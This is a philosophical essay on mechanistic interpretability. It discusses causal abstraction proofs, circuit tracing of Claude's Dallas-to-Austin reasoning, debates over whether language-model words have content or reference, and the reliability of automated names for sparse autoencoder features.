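The proof relies on a layer having room for far more activations than the inputs can produce. Sutter and colleagues first choose new coordinates so that each coordinate has a different value for every activation an input produces. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input. The input determines B₁ and B₂, so one coordinate can serve as B₁ and another as B₂, whatever the network does with them.

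An interchange intervention then combines one coordinate from the source with other coordinates from the base. If no input produces this combination, the mapping back to the network's activations can send it anywhere. Sutter and colleagues send it to an unused activation from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. In effect, the mapping supplies the required answer for every possible intervention.

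The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs in their networks trained on the pair task and found no two with the same activations.

The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists but not that anyone can learn it. In one test, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm that carries the first object forward unchanged and does all the comparing at the end. Even the flexible mappings agreed with the algorithm only about half the time, no better than guessing. These mappings could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full set. The network still had the information, but it had moved the activations for inputs with the same answer very close together. In the third layer, the closest two activations with different answers were about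 270 times as far apart as the closest two with the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such mappings as a sign of how contrived they are. This is fair for that algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues learned nearly perfect mappings for several other algorithms.

### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first or the second of the two names. The algorithm then gives the other name. If we replace the variable's value with its value from a sentence that repeats the first name, the answer for this sentence should change to "Kristi".

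The experiments used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and intervened in a middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet the flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy in all four models when the models were untrained and had random weights. The mappings were less accurate in the small models after full training, though they still worked to some extent.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The untrained models could not solve it, so the mappings must have supplied much of what the algorithm needed. We therefore learn little about a random network from finding that a name-swapping algorithm is an abstraction of it.

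A further test gave different results for trained and untrained models. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, they could no longer find a working mapping for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. For the trained model, the flexible mapping still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. In their discussion, they report that the mapping failed to generalise, but their appendix shows that this was true only of the untrained model.

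The results for trained models also varied. In one of five further training runs, the largest model never learned the task. In another, it learned the task but no mapping worked well, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the mapping.

### Allowing only linear mappings

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable numbers, too few to store answers to a million separate interventions. Later layers can also easily use whatever a weighted sum can recover, which is a causal reason to prefer linear mappings.

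In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings followed the model's progress much more closely than flexible ones. The model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible mapping with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage, while linear mappings came close to that only once the model was fully trained.

Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known algorithm. Given three pairs of objects, the networks had to determine whether the objects matched in both of the first two pairs or in both of the last two. One algorithm checks these two conditions separately. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. Both always give the same answer. With linear mappings, accuracy was perfect for the trained algorithm and only about 0.75 or 0.65 for the alternative. With flexible mappings, the difference almost disappeared.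 This supports the remedy less than it seems to, because the training had tied each variable to a fixed set of units, so a linear mapping was bound to succeed.

The restriction also excludes some unnatural cases. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ compares the first pair, as B₁ does, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. We can still recover B₂, which is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. But to get the effect of fixing B₁ at 1, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D₂ so that it compares only the third and fourth objects. Many people would deny that this circuit uses the three-comparison algorithm. A linear mapping cannot turn the circuit into that algorithm, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ equals B₂.

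Similarly, linear probes of the Othello model did well at predicting each disc's owner but not its colour. If we allow only linear mappings, we will say that the model's variables are about owners. This may be right, but the result then depends on which variables we thought of testing.

Allowing only linear mappings requires no semantic words, since whether a mapping is linear doesn't depend on what its variables are about. But networks may also store information nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, and no linear mapping can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear mappings here too, but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Their linear mappings were sometimes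 more accurate than the model itself, so even linear mappings may learn part of the task.

### Deciding first what the states are about

Another remedy is to determine what a network's states represent and then allow only mappings that respect this. Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" expresses the idea. This remedy would make semantic vocabulary part of the explanation, because we could not say which algorithm a network runs without first saying what its states represent.

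It is difficult to find a source of content that does not depend on the mapping. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and argue that the states in between get their content from their causal role. On this view, h₃ and h₄ in the small network together represent whether the members of the second pair are the same, because they play the causal role of B₂. But we know that they play this role only because we have chosen a mapping. With unrestricted mappings, we could find states with the right role for any variable in any algorithm for the task.

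Two of Harding's criteria do not help, at least if we test them only by correlation and intervention. Every coordinate used in the proof carries full information about the input, and changing it changes the output as the algorithm requires. Asking what function training selected a state for does not settle the matter by itself, because training rewarded the network's answers, and all the competing algorithms give the same answers. To apply a theory of selected functions, we would have to examine how each part helped to produce those answers, which again raises the question of which divisions into parts are acceptable. The theory might still offer a reason to prefer one division.

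### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the broad definition of implementation and accept that some true claims of implementation explain little. They think that if we wanted to explain one network's answers to a fixed list of inputs, we could hardly ask for more than a mapping that gives full control over the network. But we usually see only a few of a system's answers and want to predict others, including what it will do after more training.

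Their point about control seems to give the contrived mappings too much credit. The theorem's third assumption already guarantees that we can get any answer from the network by choosing suitable activations. The answer key adds a rule for choosing them, and that rule comes from the algorithm, not the network. Such a mapping passes the test of predicting interventions only because someone built the predictions into it.

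New inputs are a better test. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three comparisons. If the child can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect success with pairs of arrows, which requires the arrows to affect the same internal state as the faces did. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state is not about sameness in general. Similarly, the test with different names gives us reason to say that the trained Pythia model uses the name-swapping algorithm, but not that the untrained one does.

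This approach can also use linear mappings without requiring them. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others that used only linear mappings to find causal variables in language models. The variables helped predict how the models would respond to variants of a task, for instance when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers used Turkish lira.

Whether we need semantic words again depends on the task. For names in a text, we can fit the mapping with one set of tokens, test it with another, and count how often the network and the algorithm agree, all without saying what the names refer to. But to decide whether two photographs show the same expression, we need to know which photographs belong together, and we can't determine that from their pixels. We could ask people to sort them and treat the result as a fact about human behaviour, as we did with the dictionary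 for translations. We would then avoid semantic words for the network's internal states, but would rely on people's understanding of faces to set up the test.

### Mistakes and less accurate models

Real networks rarely agree with a simple algorithm under every intervention. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, therefore defines approximate abstraction, which measures how far the two sides of the condition agree. Using this measure requires choosing how to score a disagreement, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores, for example by taking the average or the worst case. The simplest version, interchange intervention accuracy, scores each intervention 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ, then averages the scores.

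If we give the small network inputs other than 0 and 1, it becomes an approximate case. For the input 1, 0, 0.004, 0, both pairs contain different numbers, so the three comparisons give "match". But p is 1, q is 0.004, and

y = 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004 ≈ 0.002,

so the network answers "no match". It is natural to call this a mistake and to say that the network treated 0.004 and 0 as the same number.

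However, another causal model describes the network exactly. It has the variables p and q and answers "match" whenever the larger is at most 199 times the smaller. It gives the same answer as the network for every input, including this one, so by its standard the network makes no mistake.

Even if we keep the three comparisons, it is unclear which state is wrong. Under the original translation, h₃ and h₄ are unequal, so B₂ correctly has the value for "different" and the error must occur later. If we instead count nearly equal values as equal, B₂ has the value for "same", which is wrong.

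Geiger and colleagues raise the same problem for any network that almost implements the three comparisons. Suppose one pair of different objects puts the network into the state that identical objects usually produce, and it gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that the state misrepresents the pair. But a model that includes this one exception would fit the network perfectly, as with the adding network that got one sum wrong, and by their definition the network implements that model and not the three-comparison model. To call the state mistaken, we may have to prefer the simpler three-comparison model even though it is less accurate.

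They suggest two reasons for doing so. A larger system that contains the network might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler model might predict more, because simple algorithms are more likely to hold for new inputs. The second reason can justify calling a state mistaken without an independent standard of correctness, but only when the simpler model predicts better. In the small network it doesn't, because the rule with 199 is just as short and always gives the right prediction.

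## Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas

For the pair task, researchers began with an algorithm and searched a network for it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead began with the activity of a network, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They divided this activity into features, traced how the features affected each other, and inferred from this which steps had led to an answer.

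The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. But the model might have been trained on similar sentences and stored a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", which would produce the same output as going through Texas.

### Tracing the steps

Single units are hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the layers that contain them. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active at any moment, and researchers label each one according to the texts that activate it. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method and applies it to an 18-layer model.

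The substitute only approximates the original. For each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference, and they copy the attention patterns from Claude. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. This gives a graph with features as its nodes and contributions as its edges. They remove the weakest nodes and edges and group related features by hand. The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has two main routes:

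"Dallas" features → "Texas" features → "say Austin" features → "Austin"

"capital" features → "say a capital" features → "say Austin" features → "Austin".

The "Dallas" features also raise the score of "Austin" without going through "Texas", so the model seems to use the intermediate step and a direct association at the same time. Another feature lowers the score of "Austin" where that word is likely to come next. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

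### Blocking and swapping features

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature's value to a negative multiple of the original. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led Claude to continue with words that were not capitals.

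The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring these effects. Even so, their procedure guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, because it blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer, and features before that layer must then respond as the graph predicts. The researchers regard the changes in the model's output as the best evidence because the procedure does not guarantee them.

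Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" features leading to "Sacramento". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that were not US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

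We should not generalise too quickly from this example, because Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the last position draws information from "Dallas".

### Leaving Texas out

To see whether the "Texas" features have to refer to Texas, we can rename them. Let F be the group labelled "Texas", F′ the group labelled "California" and G the group labelled "say a capital". The account then becomes:

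"Dallas" raises F, and "Oakland" raises F′;

F and G together raise "Austin", and F′ and G together raise "Sacramento".

This version mentions only tokens and activations, yet it predicts the result of the swap, because the Oakland run had already shown which token F′ leads to. The prediction would be the same if F referred to a different state, or to nothing.

The labels help us predict untested cases, because we can look up a state's capital instead of running a prompt. But "Texas" describes F only roughly. One feature in the group is active in texts about Texas law and government, and that activity hardly matters for this prompt.

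### One state behind many answers

The swap also bears on whether the model knows that Dallas is in Texas. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Tacit knowledge lies between merely behaving as if one followed a rule and having the rule written down in a database. Davies requires three things:

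1. The system's inputs and outputs have a semantic description.
2. Inputs and outputs that share a pattern of meaning also share a cause inside the system, a "causal common factor".
3. The inputs in such a group have a common property that engages this factor.

Budding illustrates the second condition with a toy network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". A network with tacit knowledge would use one process for both sentences, so a single intervention should change both answers, whereas a network that had memorised the sentences would use a separate process for each. Davies thought neural networks fail the third condition, because a word such as "coffee" produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding argues that a network meets the condition if inputs with similar meanings have vectors that lie close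 together.

Her main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited facts in older models such as GPT-J. In simplified form, a weight matrix W in a middle layer turns a vector k, computed at the end of "Eiffel Tower", into a vector v that favours "Paris". To make it produce another vector v*, which favours "Rome", we can change W to

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k).

For any other input vector k′, the layer's output then changes by

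(v* − v)(k · k′) / (k · k).

The answer changes almost as much for a paraphrase that produces nearly the same vector as the original sentence, but not at all for an unrelated sentence whose vector is at right angles to k. Meng and colleagues' method adds a correction for the other vectors that usually occur in that layer. Their edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged, as we would expect of a causal common factor.

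Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that editing other layers worked about as well as editing the one where a fact seemed to be stored, so a successful edit doesn't establish where a model stored the fact.

By Davies's standard, the step from "Dallas" to F is tacit knowledge that Dallas is in Texas if many different answers depend on it. In that case, replacing F with F′ should also change the model's answers about the governor or the largest city of the state containing Dallas, but not its answers about Chicago. The published swap tests only the capital. Some of the influence on "Austin" also bypasses F, so the model may have this knowledge only to a degree.

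Davies's conditions use semantic words, but mainly to sort sentences into groups. Budding says the causal common factor itself need not have a semantic description. We could even reverse the procedure by first finding which answers change together when we intervene on a state, and only then noticing that they all concern the same fact.

### A psychology without content

Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, restates the argument against content in psychology that he first published in 1978. It has two premises:

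1. A psychological explanation should use only states and properties that depend entirely on the organism's current internal physical state.
2. What a belief is about does not depend entirely on that state.

Stich supports the second premise by imagining an exact physical duplicate of himself in a distant part of the universe. Stich believes that Eisenhower played golf. His duplicate says the same sentence, but the duplicate's belief is about a different statesman, whom Stich has never encountered. One belief could be true and the other false, even though the two brains are identical. If both premises are true, psychology should not explain behaviour by what beliefs are about.

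Stich proposes replacing content with syntactic types. A brain state belongs to a syntactic type because its causal interactions with other states match the formal relations among sentences or other abstract objects, not because it has a visible shape in the brain. F similarly counts as one unit because of what raises it and what it raises. But Stich was writing about older, rule-based models of the mind, and he doubts that his account fits neural networks well. His argument about duplicates applies to Claude more easily than his idea of sentences in the head.

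Critics have attacked both premises. One possible objection to the first is that doctors distinguish a sunburn from an identical burn caused by a lamp. Both burns heal in the same way, but the cause matters if we want to know how the patient got burned. Stich's principle is therefore more plausible for predicting what a system will do next than for explaining how it came to be the way it is.

Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, argues that if thinking uses an inner language, its sentences must have meanings as well as a syntax. He also points out that we can't define syntax as whatever isn't semantic, since the chemical properties of a symbol are neither syntactic nor semantic. For Claude, we could answer the second point by listing the properties of F that affect other features. But the pair task showed that we can find almost any pattern of causal relations in a network if we put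 no limits on how we look for it. So a defender of Stich must also limit the search, though the limits don't have to be semantic.

Frances Egan, replying to Stich, denies that syntactic theories such as his capture any psychological generalisations that content-based theories miss. She adds that content easily explains many regularities in behaviour that syntax seems unable to explain. For example, people who believe that the government of Texas sits in Austin may write "Austin", point to a spot on a map or drive there to protest. These movements have little in common, and the people's brains may be organised quite differently. The actions seem to belong together because they all concern the same city.

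This reply is strong for people but weaker for a model that produces only text, because we can specify the output "Austin" as a token without mentioning a city. Egan's point still applies when we compare Claude with a model that has different tokens and features, because no state in the second model has exactly the same causes and effects as F. We could describe both models in less detail, as we did when we said that the Clock and Pizza networks both add. But we would then have to choose a level of description that groups the right states together, and the most obvious guide is their shared subject matter.

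### The same text about another city

Stich's duplicates have a close counterpart in language models. The idea goes back to Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, retold in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023). On Twin Earth, a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people there use the word "water" just as we do but refer to XYZ.

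Imagine a planet on which people have written exactly the same text as we have, character for character. Their word "Dallas" refers to a city there, which lies in a state they call "Texas", with a capital they call "Austin". A company on that planet trains a model with the same program, the same random numbers and the same human rankings of its answers. If T stands for all the training data and r for the random numbers, and asterisks mark the other planet, then

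w = Train(T, r) and w* = Train(T*, r*).

Since T = T* and r = r*, the weights w and w* are the same. For every prompt x, the two models therefore also give the same probabilities:

P(next token | x, w) = P(next token | x, w*).

Every intervention also has the same effect on both planets. If a researcher on the other planet swaps F for F′, the answer changes to "Sacramento" there too. Once we know the weights and the input, we learn nothing more about the output by finding out which city the word refers to.

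The answer's truth can still differ between the two planets. Suppose the state on the other planet moves its capital to a new city the day after training ends. "Austin" is then true here and false there, although the same calculation produced both answers. A description of the mechanism alone cannot explain this difference.

### How Dallas affected the weights

The obvious reply is that the weights were shaped by texts from people who lived in Dallas, paid taxes to Texas and wrote about both. If Texans had chosen a different capital, those texts would have been different, and the model would probably have given a different answer.

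The twin case does not refute this reply. If L is the set of facts about where Dallas is and how Texas is governed, then

P(output | x, w, L) = P(output | x, w).

This equation would hold for any cause that acts only through the weights. It shows that L is not a direct cause of the output in Woodward's sense, but L may still be an indirect one.

The same distinction weakens a conclusion that Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw from a similar case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the syntax of English but entirely different meanings. If we hold the statistics of the text fixed, a model trained on English* would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. They conclude that models are not causally sensitive to whether people can understand their training data. But meaning could affect the weights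 through the text, which this comparison holds fixed. By the same reasoning, a mercury thermometer would not be sensitive to temperature, because its reading stays the same if we hold the volume of the mercury fixed.

Dallas was among the causes of Claude's weights, even though another city could have had the same effect. One could object that the identity of the city makes no difference even to the text, because people on the other planet wrote the same text about a different city. Only the relations that the two cities share would then seem to matter. But another match could have started the same forest fire, and we still say that the match someone dropped was the cause.

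This history also explains why a model's answers match an atlas, but it is hard to recount without saying what the writers were writing about. We could describe how light from road signs reached people's eyes and how their hands later moved, but the description would be enormous, and it would have to cover the many writers who have never been to Dallas and learned about it from others. "They were writing about Dallas" sums up all these histories, and whether it does more than that depends on what reference is.

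### What makes "Dallas" refer to Dallas

According to theories like Kripke's and Putnam's, reference consists largely in such a history. Mandelkern and Linzen compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who sends the same words in a text message. Everything Luke knows about Peano comes from one false sentence, since Gödel proved incompleteness. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke still says something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

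A model's training data also consists of words with such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of contact with the world does not by itself prevent a model's words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they do not claim to know whether models can have that intention.

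Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask a similar question about an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. She can't learn this from the program's calculations, because the same program could have learned from other data to predict people's political views. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the program's causal history. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report their view, a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, and this requires no intentions.

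Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has learned about "Muhammad", the name would refer to him even in an output about another Muhammad's credit score. The same problem arises for the small city of Dallas in Georgia. One could reply that later layers combine the name with its context, so different uses of the name may draw on different bodies of information. But then someone has to specify which body a particular use draws on.

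Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role semantics as an account of what models learn. They respond to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill reply that we can easily imagine postage stamps made of clear glass or too small to see. In their view, something is a postage stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn such relations from text.

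They also explain why text contains this information. People used their concepts to write the text, so it carries traces of how those concepts are related, much as measurements of the moon's path carry traces of gravity. This also explains the weights by their history, but it starts from the writers' concepts rather than the city.

The relevant relations for F would include its links to "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". These links are the same on both planets, so the twin models' words have the same meaning in this respect. However, Piantadosi and Hill also count reference as an optional aspect of a word's full conceptual role. If we include reference, the two models' words for the city differ in meaning, and we can no longer determine the whole role from a model's internal states alone.

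### The case for meaningless outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all three accounts of how a model's words could have meaning. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". It turns out to be a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, seemingly because she meant the animal, even though the sentence would be true in the other sense of "bat".

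These intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for each kind of bat, and her intention consists in how the thought containing one of these concepts explains what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything similar. They point out that it stores a single vector for "bat", and that a transformer could also process proteins or brain scans. In their view, nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language, let alone what the words mean.

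The Dallas experiment makes part of this argument less convincing. The stored vector is only the starting point, which later layers change according to the context. Claude also has an internal state that corresponds to the word "Texas" and helps to explain the answer, even though the word isn't in the prompt. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. They can reply that this state has the right kind of effects but no content, so it isn't a thought about Texas. But that reply needs support from something other than the way the model processes its inputs. Signals in a single nerve cell don't indicate what they encode either, and few people would conclude that Sita has no thoughts.

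Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs nevertheless seem meaningful. Readers treat a text as if a competent speaker had produced it, and so give it an "ersatz" meaning. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and a model's answer includes the word "bat", we take the word to mean the animal, because that reading makes the answer relevant and informative. We can learn something true this way even if the output has no meaning of its own.

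The table compares what each view implies for the two planets.

| View | What gives "Dallas" its meaning or reference | The twin models' words |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The history of the word in a speech community | Refer to different cities, if the models belong to such communities |
| Cappelen and Dever | The dominant causal source of the information from training | Refer to different cities |
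| Piantadosi and Hill | Its relations to other concepts, with reference as an optional part | Have the same meaning, apart from any reference |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | A speaker's intentions | Have no meaning |

None of these views changes the explanation in terms of F and G. Someone who thinks "Austin" is a meaningless string can still use the explanation to predict the result of a swap.

### Functional role as meaning or as its substitute

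Stich could accept the same account of F and G as Piantadosi and Hill. Piantadosi and Hill think the relations it describes are a large part of having a meaning, while Stich thinks they make meaning unnecessary in psychology.

The difference can look like a mere choice of words. Stich considers Jerry Fodor's proposal that duplicates share a second kind of content, "narrow" content, even when their beliefs are about different people. Fodor said he was ready to give Stich "everything except what he wants". Stich was not sure what it would take to show that narrow content is really a kind of content.

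However, someone with a theory of meaning has to answer questions that someone with a substitute can ignore, such as when two systems mean the same thing. Claude and a geography teacher connect "Texas" with different words and experiences, so the word plays a somewhat different role in each. If any difference in role changed the meaning, they could never agree or disagree about Texas. A conceptual role theorist therefore needs to say which differences matter. With Stich's approach, we can describe each system separately and group their states only when this improves our predictions.

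A theory of meaning also has to account for truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate the problem with the word "and". A model may follow all the usual rules for it, such as moving from "A and B" to "A". But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false. They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already have a meaning. As with the network that could be adding or multiplying, the pattern of causes does not determine what the states are about. Conceptual role theorists can accept this and add something outside the system that does, such as the history of the words, but then their theory no longer explains meaning by role alone.

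The California swap raises both questions. After the swap, the model answers a question about Dallas with "Sacramento". We could say that the researchers have given it the false belief that Dallas is in California, or that they have made it answer a different question, about the capital of California, correctly. A theory of meaning should help us choose between these descriptions. Someone who uses functional role only as a substitute for meaning doesn't need to choose, and can just say that F′ and G together make "Sacramento" a more likely output.

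## Putting names on internal features

When we called the "Texas" features F, we could still predict the result of the swap from the account of the Dallas prompt. Nobody can name 30 million features by hand, so researchers have other language models name most of them. Whether a name does more than help us find a feature again depends on what we can predict from it.

### From activations to a description

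Most named features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few parts at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D z + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction which that feature adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training minimises

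‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for vectors of only 2,304 numbers. This can work if the superposition hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, a network's activations represent more features than they have dimensions, which is possible because few features are active at once.

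This training does not involve words. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, pick out the passages that activate the feature most, and ask a second language model what these have in common. They then check the answer on other passages. In a typical version of this procedure, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which presents a model built to have few active units, used GPT-4o-mini to describe each of 100 randomly chosen units. GPT-4o-mini then judged from the description alone whether each of 20 new passages activated the unit, as ten of them did. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the units of an ordinary small model and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues report a similar score of 0.90 for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

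These scores make the descriptions look more precise than they are, because half of the test passages activate the unit. Suppose that a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge is right 86.6% of the time about active and silent passages alike. Of all the passages that the judge picks out, the share that really activate the feature is then

0.866 × 0.001 / (0.866 × 0.001 + 0.134 × 0.999) ≈ 0.006,

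or fewer than one in 150. The choice of passages matters in practice too. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested names only on random fragments of text, the scores were significantly lower than when the test included the fragments with the highest activations. The autoencoder's features still did better than the alternatives.

### Names for causes and names for effects

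A name based on the passages that activate a feature describes what turns the feature on, but not necessarily how it affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output turned towards war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have suggested alone.

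They compared several ways of naming about 12,000 features from four models. One used passages that activate the feature, as before. Another multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns vectors into output scores, and based the name on the tokens with the highest and lowest results. A third amplified the feature and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

The researchers then tested each name in two ways. In the first test, a language model used the name to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The name passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the second, the researchers generated texts while amplifying the feature and, separately, two random others. A judge had to use the name to pick out the feature's texts from the three sets, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Names based on activating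 passages usually did better on the first test and worse on the second, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percent. Names that combined the methods did best on both, with one exception on the first test.

The difference between causes and effects is clear when a feature has only one of them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that amplifying a feature has little meaningful influence on the text if the feature responds to a concept but does not raise the probability of related tokens. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for a feature for Portuguese. Many of the features they submitted distinguished Portuguese text from other text well, but only a few made the model write Portuguese. One of these, feature 41424, turned answers to unrelated requests into fluent Portuguese. Several other submitted features did not do this on any of the six prompts.

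"Portuguese" would be a reasonable name for all of these features if we only wanted to know when they are active. By Harding's criteria, the ineffective ones carry the information, but the test gives no evidence that the model uses it. The model might still use such a feature to identify the language of a passage, which none of the six prompts asked it to do.

Someone who adds a name to a circuit diagram therefore makes at least two predictions, one about inputs and one about interventions. The prediction about interventions is harder to make from a name. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to forecast, before anyone amplifies a feature, how stable the effect will be and what else will change. It reports finding no earlier method for this. Researchers had usually amplified the feature and then measured the effects.

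### Plausible names in random networks

If the names given to features show what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should not get good ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They kept the trained token vectors in some copies and randomized them in others. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama generated the names. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and predicted from a feature's name alone whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

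In the larger models, the names for features in random networks scored about as well as those for features in trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a further control, where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector. This suggests that the random networks did so well because random weights still turn the same token into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that token.

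The names often described something broader than what activated the feature. One feature of a random network had a description that included "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". In the passages that activated it most, it was active only on the token "tasks", including in a sentence about what mitochondria do in a cell. Another feature, whose name mentioned religion, was active on "Christian", and two of its three top passages were about the fairy tales of Hans Christian Andersen.

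Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on a single token. If p_i is the share of its total activation that falls on token i, its entropy is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i,

which is 0 for a feature that only responds to one token. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and a good name. In random models, it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues are careful to say that autoencoders may well find more in trained models than in random ones, and that the average score fails to show it.

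The name about tasks and jobs also has some use, since it picks out the right passages. It fails when we take it literally and expect "duties" or "chores" to activate the feature. A better description, which needs no semantic words, is that the feature responds to the token "tasks".

Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the conditions under which it is active. In another, they fixed the weights that determine those conditions. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on naming (0.87 against 0.90) and about as well on a test of making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

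The naming result is not so surprising for the version with random directions, because training still determined which texts activated each feature. The result on targeted changes is more worrying, because we would expect an intervention to expose a feature unrelated to how the model works. A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests what goes wrong. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. Three accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth found 99.9% of the directions, but only 43% when some occurred much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models.

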